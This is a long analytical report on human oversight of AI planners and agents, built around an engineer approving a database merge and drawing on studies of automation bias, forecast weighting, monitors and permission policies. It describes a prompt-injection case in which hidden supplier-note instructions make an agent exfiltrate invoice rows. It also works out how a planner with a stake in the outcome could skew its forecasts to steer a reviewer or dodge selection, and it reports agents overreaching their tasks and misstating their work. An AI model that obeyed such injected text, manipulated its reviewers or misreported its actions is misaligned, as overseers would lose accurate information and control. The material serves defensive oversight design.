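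Finally, the medical researchers attached definite wrong answers to particular cases and usually scored each response as right or wrong. The overconfident assistant made errors of varying size, people could question it, and a forecast that moved partway towards the truth counted as an improvement. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters most. An engineer reviewing a familiar kind of merge is probably more like the radiologist, while one estimating the load on a system she has never used is more like these forecasters.

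The overconfident assistant may also have done harm that doesn't show up in the individual averages. Without the Bitcoin question, its users' median forecasts had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the good assistant's users. The assistant may have prevented wild guesses while shifting everyone's forecasts in the same wrong direction. This result is fragile, because including the Bitcoin question reverses it. But an experiment by Fügener and colleagues also found that AI advice can improve individual accuracy while making a crowd's combined judgment worse. If five engineers read the same forecast before voting on a merge, their votes may be much less informative than five separate opinions.

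### How far people move towards an AI forecast

Researchers often describe the influence of advice by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × advice*

If the engineer expects a merge to save 50 hours a month, the planner forecasts 70, and *w* is 0.65, her revised estimate is 63.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, estimated these weights in a game in which 69 people on a university course acted as city managers. The players forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw a recommendation, and could then revise their forecasts. The weight was 0.65 when the recommendation was attributed to the city's own AI system, and 0.55 when it was attributed to a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the city's system), so the source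 may have made no difference. The researchers wrote all the recommendations in advance, so no live AI was involved.

The estimates also depend on the method. Averaging each person's proportional movement gives weights of only 0.38 to 0.44. In the higher figures, rounds count for more when the advice was far from the person's first forecast, so people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds.

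When people saw recommendations from both AI systems, they gave 0.37 of the weight to the city's system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first forecast. The two systems together had a weight of 0.65, the same as the city's system had when people saw only its recommendation. If both forecasts are 20 hours too high, they raise the engineer's estimate by 13 hours, as much as the city's forecast would alone.

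A planner that knows what the second forecaster will say can also compensate for it. Liu and Sinchaisri work out what an adviser should recommend to steer someone's final estimate to a chosen number. Suppose the engineer starts at 50 hours and the planner gains if she ends at 65. If she gives the planner's forecast a weight of 0.65 and sees no second forecast, the planner would have to report about 73 hours. If she also sees a second forecast of 55 hours and uses the weights from the game, the planner would have to report about 87. The second forecast then provides no protection, which is another reason to hide it from the planner.

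People may also not bother to get a second opinion. In some rounds of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. As the code grew longer and the time limit shorter, the share of rounds in which they saw the recommendation fell from 51 to 20 percent. Of the 69 participants, 20 didn't see it in any of these rounds.

How much people revise their estimates also depends on the direction of the advice. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed photographs of faces to 377 people, who estimated the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimates. People revised most when the verdict contradicted a strong view and barely at all when it confirmed one.

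In the experiment, the people who had been nearly certain of the opposite of the AI's answer moved furthest, whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would usually recommend the reverse. Suppose the AI answers "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who are not. Someone who starts at 50 percent should move up 25 points, to 75 percent, while someone who starts at 5 percent should move up only about 9 points, to 14 percent.

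If the same is true of plan approval, a reassuring forecast will most influence an engineer who was almost sure the plan was harmful, which is when her own judgment would have been most useful. More encouragingly, agreement from the AI hardly raised people's confidence when it was already above about 62 percent, so there was little sign of the double counting seen in radiologists. However, guessing ages from photographs is very different from forecasting, and the AI gave verdicts rather than probabilities.

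### Who gains from an AI forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues found no sign that their assistants helped weaker forecasters more than stronger ones, although they measured skill with only a few short questions. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people used AI. Participants worked in teams of three but made individual forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Some teams could consult one of four language models. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 percent would score 25.

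| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than people without AI, and on average they did worse than if they had always said 50 percent. Ming's notes suggest they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than challenge it. If so, an engineer who decides first and then asks the planner to confirm her decision could end up worse off than if she hadn't asked.

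This evidence is weak. Two of the groups have only nine people each, and teammates probably influenced one another. Ming also sorted people into styles afterwards, so the table doesn't show that a style caused good or bad forecasts. The nine who reasoned with the AI scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, and might have forecast well anyway. Among people with AI, general cognitive ability hardly predicted accuracy, but the ability to take another person's perspective modestly predicted it.

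People can also contribute without seeing a model's reasoning. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let researchers bet alongside software agents on whether 30 published findings would hold up in repeat studies. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat agent-only markets, but not in marketing or education. With five findings per field, the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

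### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI forecast is most useful when it is right where the first one is wrong. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models, where 1 means a perfect correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise.

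That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of all questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not by itself show that the models share mistakes. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved "yes" and questions that resolved "no".

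Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people, but the effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.36). On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd later moved towards the models' forecasts, but it was also moving towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points for every 10 points between its forecast and the models', with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

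This is weak evidence that no influence exists. If the real effect were as large as the estimate, the test would have had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. The second measurement came from early 2023, before the three models in the study existed, so forecasters could have consulted only earlier chatbots. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, which were far less accurate than they were.

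The models in Spiro's study are now several generations old. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 113 Metaculus questions, but it measured how much their forecasts differed rather than repeating Spiro's calculation. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

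The researchers then averaged every permitted combination of five forecasts from the five models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, so it helped because its forecasts differed from the others'.

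The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, picked the best of 101 teams using the same 113 questions they scored it on, so its score is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse. They give no confidence intervals and treat only the ranking of the models' contributions as robust.

A model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini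 model. Each answer was either right or wrong, so Spiro's problem with the shared outcome does not arise.

Much of this advantage disappeared when people had an AI's help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people without help were right 37 percent of the time, and people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right 21 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped similarly with a different form of help from Gemini. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, people without help missed about 10 percent, while people with help missed 15 or 19 percent, depending on the kind of help. People with help also accepted more of the safe plans. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the changes, but the pattern resembles the copying that some doctors show.

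### When using an AI forecast is sure to help

Even if an AI's errors differ from the engineer's, she may not know how good its forecasts are, and therefore how much weight to give them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when she can be certain to benefit from them anyway.

Let *θ* be the number of hours a merge actually saves, *H* the engineer's own best estimate and *A* the AI's forecast, each measured as a difference from its average. The engineer can easily compare many of the AI's forecasts with her own estimates, but she has few results, so she does not know how closely *A* follows *θ*. She considers using *H* + *bA* instead of *H* alone, where *b* is the weight she gives the AI's forecast.

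Under Byun and Wilder's assumptions, some positive weight is certain to reduce her average squared error if and only if:

*γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)*

Two of these terms use covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. The last column gives numbers for an example in which the real savings have a standard deviation of 10 hours.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
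| *δ* | Lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that she considers possible | 60 |
| *γ* | Highest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible | 10 |
| *Var(H \| θ)* | Variance of her estimates for merges with the same real saving, which is the noise in her judgment | 25 |
| *Var(H)* | Variance of her estimates over all merges | 50 |

The right-hand side is 60 × 25 / 50, or 30. Since *γ* is only 10, using the AI is certain to help. The guaranteed reduction in average squared error is:

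*(δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H) − γ)² / Var(A)*

If the AI's forecasts have a variance of 200, the guaranteed reduction in her average squared error is (30 − 10)² / 200, or 2. Her error without the AI is 50, so a weight of 0.1 is guaranteed to lower it only to 48. The gain is small because the weight has to be safe even if the AI is as poor as she fears. If the AI's covariance with the truth is really 100, the same weight lowers her error to 40. Had she known the covariance, she could have used a weight of 0.3 and lowered her error to 32.

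Suppose *γ* is 40 instead of 10. This is above 30, so no positive weight is certain to help. The AI might still improve her estimates, but it might also make them worse.

Because the engineer knows how the AI's forecasts covary with her own estimates, the condition simplifies: the forecasts must have a higher covariance with the truth than with her estimates. In the first case, the covariance with the truth is at least 60 and the covariance with her estimates is exactly 40, so the AI passes. In the second, they are at least 60 and exactly 70, so the AI may just be repeating her estimates. A planner that has learned the engineer's opinions could fail this test even if its forecasts are usually good.

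A judge whose estimates are noisier passes the test more easily. If the engineer's estimates are very good, even modest error shared with the AI can remove the guarantee that the AI will help. Byun and Wilder point out that when errors overlap, AI is sure to help mostly where the person is weak, which makes the arrangement closer to automation than to teamwork.

In real data, the paper found that people's errors and AI errors were positively correlated. The correlation was 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench. The second figure is doubtful because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, both far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Superforecasters do much better than that on ForecastBench, so there may be a problem with the data.

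Byun and Wilder also changed the AI's instructions to try to make its errors less like the human forecasters' errors. Only one of 12 attempts produced a negative correlation. In that attempt, on the survey experiments, telling the model to argue against the obvious answer changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. It also raised the model's average squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. But the error of the combined human and AI forecasts fell from 0.00510 to 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the adjusted human forecasts alone. The less accurate AI forecasts were slightly more useful here because their errors differed more from the human ones.

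### Choosing a second forecaster

The reason is clearest when two forecasts are averaged with equal weight. Aitchison and colleagues cite an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

*squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average*

Suppose a merge will really save 60 hours and the planner forecasts 70. A second forecaster predicts 69, which is slightly better, but the average of the two is 69.5, still 9.5 hours too high. A third predicts 48, which is worse than either, but averaging it with the planner's 70 gives 59, only 1 hour too low.

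One lucky case proves little, so the same comparison is needed over many merges. If two unbiased forecasters' errors have standard deviations *σ₁* and *σ₂* and a correlation of *ρ*, the errors of their average have a variance of:

*(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4*

Suppose the planner's errors have a standard deviation of 10 hours, and the company can afford one more forecaster:

| Second forecaster | Its own error (hours) | Correlation with planner's errors | Error of the average (hours) |
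|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model of the same kind | 9 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| A weaker source with different evidence | 12 | 0.1 | 8.2 |

The weaker source is the better addition. Averaging the planner's forecast with the stronger model's is slightly worse than using the stronger model alone.

Accuracy still matters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if all the models' errors were independent, the best choice would be the most accurate models. A source can also be too inaccurate to be given equal weight. If its errors had a standard deviation of 20 hours and no correlation with the planner's, the simple average would have an error of 11.2 hours, worse than the planner alone, so the company would have to give that source less weight.

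For harmful plans, the company can instead count how many both the planner and a checker miss. Suppose the planner's forecast misses 20 of 100 harmful plans. One checker misses 15 of the 100, including 14 of the planner's 20. Another misses 30, including only 6 of the planner's 20. If the company rejects every plan that the planner or the checker flags, 14 harmful plans get through with the first checker and 6 with the second. The comparison is fair only if both checkers raise about the same number of false alarms.

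Majority voting can waste the benefit of having different forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

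It is also hard to tell which source to believe when they disagree. Shi and colleagues would have reached 78 percent accuracy if they could always have chosen correctly between people's answers and Sonnet's. But across the 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources they tried, the best selection rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source alone. Until someone finds a reliable way to choose, the engineer should treat a warning from one forecaster as a reason to rehearse the plan, even if the others disagree.

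## What to show the reviewer and in what order

The engineer's judgment is most useful when it differs from the planner's, and some of that difference disappears if she reads the forecast first. A company can try to preserve the difference by having her record her judgment before it shows her the forecast.

### Judging before seeing the forecast

Many public bodies show the reviewer the AI's estimate first. In Catalonia, officials see a computer's estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, note that the officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

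Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on when to show people an AI's estimate. In the first, 150 Spanish adults judged defendants in three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards the same verdict. Half saw an AI's estimate of guilt before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterwards. The estimate was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong estimates made judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw them first. Part of this result follows from the design, because people who judged first had not yet seen the error. For plan approval, it also matters whether people who judge first keep to their judgment once they see the AI's answer.

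*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, and found that these reduced overreliance more than explanations did. As Agudo and colleagues describe the experiment, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. When the AI was wrong, participants who had answered before seeing its answer did better and followed it less than those who had seen its answer first, but they still followed it sometimes.

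*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the best test with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, and the others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds, and they agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its answers first improved their accuracy only marginally because it also led radiologists to accept its mistakes.

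Other results are less favorable to judging first. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, making their own reading first barely protected radiologists from a manipulated recommendation. In Ming's pilot study, forecasters who used an AI to check an earlier guess did worse than people without AI.

Reviewers who are more confident in their first judgment may be less likely to switch to the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people gave an answer and then saw a different one from an AI. They switched to the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36 percent when it was highest. Kovach and colleagues found that people who were nearly certain of the opposite answer moved furthest. Both findings can be true, because Kovach and colleagues measured changes in a probability, and a person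 can move a long way without switching sides.

Recording a judgment is therefore probably not enough without a rule for when the forecast disagrees with it. The company could let the engineer freely change an approval to a rejection, but require new evidence, such as a rehearsal, before she changes a rejection to an approval. In the 1,000-plan example, this could cut the number of harmful plans that get through from 18 to 6 if copying was the cause, but the number would stay at 18 if the cause was shared difficulty. More of her false alarms would also stand, so the company has to make rehearsals easy to get.

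Judging first did not make the radiologists take longer, although Fogliato and colleagues cite other ways of forcing thought that did. The radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A disagreement should therefore trigger a second look automatically. *To Trust or to Think* also found a trade-off between how much people liked and trusted a system and how well they performed with it. The benefits of forcing thought went disproportionately to people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company lets its engineers vote on the interface, they may choose one that makes them easier to mislead.

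For the database merge, the engineer would first see the exact commands, the order of steps and the rehearsal logs, without the planner's forecast or commentary. She would then write down her estimate of the chance of harm, her main worry, and what she has checked.

### What the forecast should state

The planner's forecast should then cover a fixed set of questions. People should choose most of them, because a planner that chooses its own can leave out important consequences. The questions can come from a standard set for database changes and from any worries the engineer has just written down.

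For each consequence, the planner gives a probability and a date. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. It also cites another experiment in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust. The form should therefore show the planner's past record next to its probabilities.

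This is the first part of the form for the merge, with invented figures:

| Consequence | Chance if the merge runs on Saturday night | Chance if the tables stay as they are | How the team will check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer record is lost or altered by 9 a.m. on Monday | 2% | 0.1% | Compare the table with Saturday's backup |
| The website stops taking orders for over 10 minutes by 9 a.m. on Monday | 3% | 1% | Read the server log |
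| An invoice goes to an outdated address within 30 days | 1% | 15% | Count returned invoices |
| A customer who refused marketing email receives one within 30 days | Not assessed | 0.5% | Compare the email log with Saturday's backup |
| The team traces any other incident to the customer tables within 30 days | 4% | 3% | Review incident reports |

The second part gives the conditions and the evidence:

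| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact plan | Version 7; a change to any step cancels the forecast | Version control |
| Assumptions | Backup at midnight; two engineers on call; no other program writes to the tables during the copy | Planner |
| Evidence | Rehearsal of version 7 on Thursday's copy, with no mismatched records | Rehearsal log |
| Not assessed | Programs that use the marketing field; orders placed during the copy | Planner and engineer |
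| Point of no return | Deletion of the old tables, which needs separate approval after Monday's check | Engineer |
| Search | Best of ten drafts | Planner's run log |
| Past record | Of 40 merges given a 97 to 99 percent chance of losing nothing, 38 lost nothing | Forecast log |

The comparison with doing nothing can change the decision. The merge column alone shows the engineer several new risks, but the next column shows that an invoice is much more likely to go astray if the tables are left alone. The 2 percent estimate for losing records may be too low, since 2 of 40 similar merges lost records. But two failures are too few to be sure, because a true rate of 2 percent could easily produce them.

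She can see from the "not assessed" entry what to ask for next. If the row about marketing email were missing, she might take that as reassurance. In interviews for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed an agent's web searches wanted to know about the sources it had not consulted. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The paper also suggests separating requirements that the evidence contradicts from those for which the agent found no evidence.

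The last column of the first table addresses a different problem, which is that people can mistake a lot of checking for evidence that the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied considerably. An engineer can also run a dozen checks on a merged table without comparing it with the backup. Naming the decisive check in advance makes this mistake less likely.

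### Where the statement of consequences comes from

Tidy presentation can make a false statement more convincing. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used a web agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Their second study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, though a sensible plan is only weak evidence that each step worked.

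In the third study, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using either the ordinary display or a new one that listed requirements and assumptions and linked them to screenshots. They took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 to 77 percent, and the reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. But their average confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

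With 12 people, the size of these effects is very uncertain. Still, the design suggests a cause for the false confidence. The researchers based the display on the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green check mark.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) takes the facts from a separate record instead. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

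Their system records the commands the agent issues and their observed effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. It also tracks where each file came from, using a cautious rule:

*recorded origins of a new file = all recorded origins of every file the agent used to write it*

The rule may list an origin whose contents the agent didn't copy, but it prevents sensitive origins from dropping out of the record. Before an important action, the system works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. It shows the reviewer the user's original restriction, the exact action, a one-sentence statement of the consequence, and links to the events that support it. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

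To test the display, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half were about actions that broke the user's restrictions. The first three interfaces showed progressively more information, ending with the log. The fourth showed the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence.

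| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact tool, file and recipient added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

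Unsafe approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first interface to the last. About 22 of those points came from showing people more facts and 8 from organizing them. After statistical adjustment, organizing the facts reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence statement may therefore have had no effect on approvals. If the true reduction is 7.9 points, a study would need roughly 90 people per interface to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

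People who saw the statement also understood the situations slightly better than those who saw the log, but that difference was uncertain too. They decided about five seconds faster. The statement did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps; people approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe actions with either interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

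The interfaces that stopped more unsafe actions also stopped more legitimate ones. If the same rates applied to 100 unsafe and 900 legitimate plans, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement would stop about 31 more unsafe plans and about 50 more legitimate ones. Those rates may not hold in the workplace. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, the volunteers were not professional reviewers, and half the actions they saw were unsafe. People who rarely see an unsafe action may behave quite differently.

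Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, which a real system can't guarantee. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor identified 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked enough evidence for 6. When it had access to only part of the agent's activity, it caught 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it had access to everything. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice a false statement from such a monitor, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident monitor could itself produce automation bias.

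A monitor of this kind also can't forecast. It can record that version 7 drops the marketing field, because the commands show that, but it can't estimate how likely the website is to slow down on Saturday night. A team can use the monitor's record to check the exact plan, the evidence and the effects visible in the commands. For effects that depend on the future, the team still needs the planner's probabilities and a way to score them.

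### Which decisions to send to a person

Better forms take time to read, so a company also has to limit how many requests each person faces. One way is to have people write permission rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had set, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

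One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight necessary actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven unauthorized ones, to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data.

| Method | Unauthorized actions blocked | Requests per person | Average total time |
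|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic review | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Rules written in advance blocked the fewest unauthorized actions. The difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from automatic review did not. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unauthorized actions that went ahead in this group.

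Yan preregistered the main comparison, but later recruits all went to the rules group, so the assignment was not fully random. The results also need careful interpretation because an unauthorized action isn't necessarily harmful. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad it did. Still, the experiment shows that fewer requests don't necessarily make people stricter. Automatic review cut the number of requests almost by half, and people then approved 46 percent of the unauthorized actions, compared with 40 percent when they decided on everything, though fatigue may have mattered little in such a short session.

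A rule prevents harm only if it decides some cases without the reviewer. For example, the company could block any deletion that lacks a verified backup, without asking the engineer. The software that applies the rule also has to recognize a deletion, and checking the actual command is safer than relying on a tool's description. When Yan tested a language model that classified tools from their descriptions, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

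Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should handle clear violations and people should handle cases where the evidence is incomplete. In their tests of two agents, automatic blocking cut the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 runs each. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. But when part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77 percent. Sending those cases to a person could allow some of the blocked tasks to be completed.

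No study has established how many plans one person can review well. A company can still compare a quick look at every plan with a careful look at some of them. Suppose an engineer has five hours for 100 plans, of which 10 are harmful. She could spend 3 minutes on each and catch half of the harmful ones, or 5 in all. If she instead spends 15 minutes on each of the 20 plans with the worst forecasts, and those include 8 of the 10 harmful ones, a catch rate of 80 percent would stop 6.4 on average. Careful review of a selection is better when:

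*share of harmful plans in the selection × catch rate with careful review > catch rate with quick review*

With these invented catch rates, the selection has to contain more than 62.5 percent of the harmful plans (0.5 / 0.8). A planner with slanted forecasts could defeat this method by keeping its worst plans out of the selection. So the company should also send the engineer any plan that she could not undo, that has no close precedent, or that two forecasters disagree about, plus a few chosen at random.

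Which plans people see may matter more than how well they correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer. The supervision method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

The timing of requests matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's progress during a task rather than only at the end. The experiment measured preference, not safety, but a check before the old tables disappear is more useful than one afterwards.

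Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they grant permissions. They recommend showing more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "yes" because they are tired. Even if the engineer has approved 30 merges in a row, the software should keep asking.

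They also recommend distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. If the engineer rejects a merge because she doesn't want the marketing field removed, the planner should not propose another version that removes it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require providers to design the high-risk systems among these so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

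These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products under Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

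Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one harmonized standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development.

An agent that merges a shop's customer tables would probably not count as high-risk, but one that selects job applicants probably would. Even where Article 14 applies, it does not set a maximum miss rate or say whether reviewers should judge before seeing a forecast. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias may not help much on its own, since wrong advice still appeared to mislead the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial despite their training.

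Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They also recommend layered oversight, with some people checking individual outputs and others looking for patterns across many cases. A colleague who reads the log each month can see that the planner's forecasts have become less accurate since spring, which an engineer can't see from reviewing one merge.

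Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A company could likewise require two engineers to separately verify any merge it can't undo. Each engineer should record a judgment before seeing the forecast or the other's answer.

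## Testing the whole procedure

A company can have an accurate planner, able engineers and a clear approval form and still approve harmful plans. Testing each part separately doesn't show what an engineer does when she is given a wrong forecast.

Airport security has had the same problem. Full-body scanners mark suspicious spots on an outline of the passenger, and an officer then has to find out what is there. *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was not analyzing data from bomb drills that could have shown how well officers did this. GAO later noted that the scanners' effectiveness depended on both the machine and the officers, but the TSA had left the officers out of its measure.

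In plan approval, the figure a team is most likely to lack is the share of harmful plans with reassuring forecasts that the engineer approves. Data on this accumulate slowly in everyday work, because such plans are rare and nobody recognizes them at the time, so the team has to plant some to measure it.

### Planting errors

A planted error is a known bad plan or false forecast that the team gives a reviewer to see whether she catches it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that US regulators already require similar tests. The TSA projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws and flawed proposals at AI companies too. They found no published test of the people at these companies who review what automatic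 monitors flag.

A test of plan approval needs four kinds of case:

| What the engineer sees | What her decisions show | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
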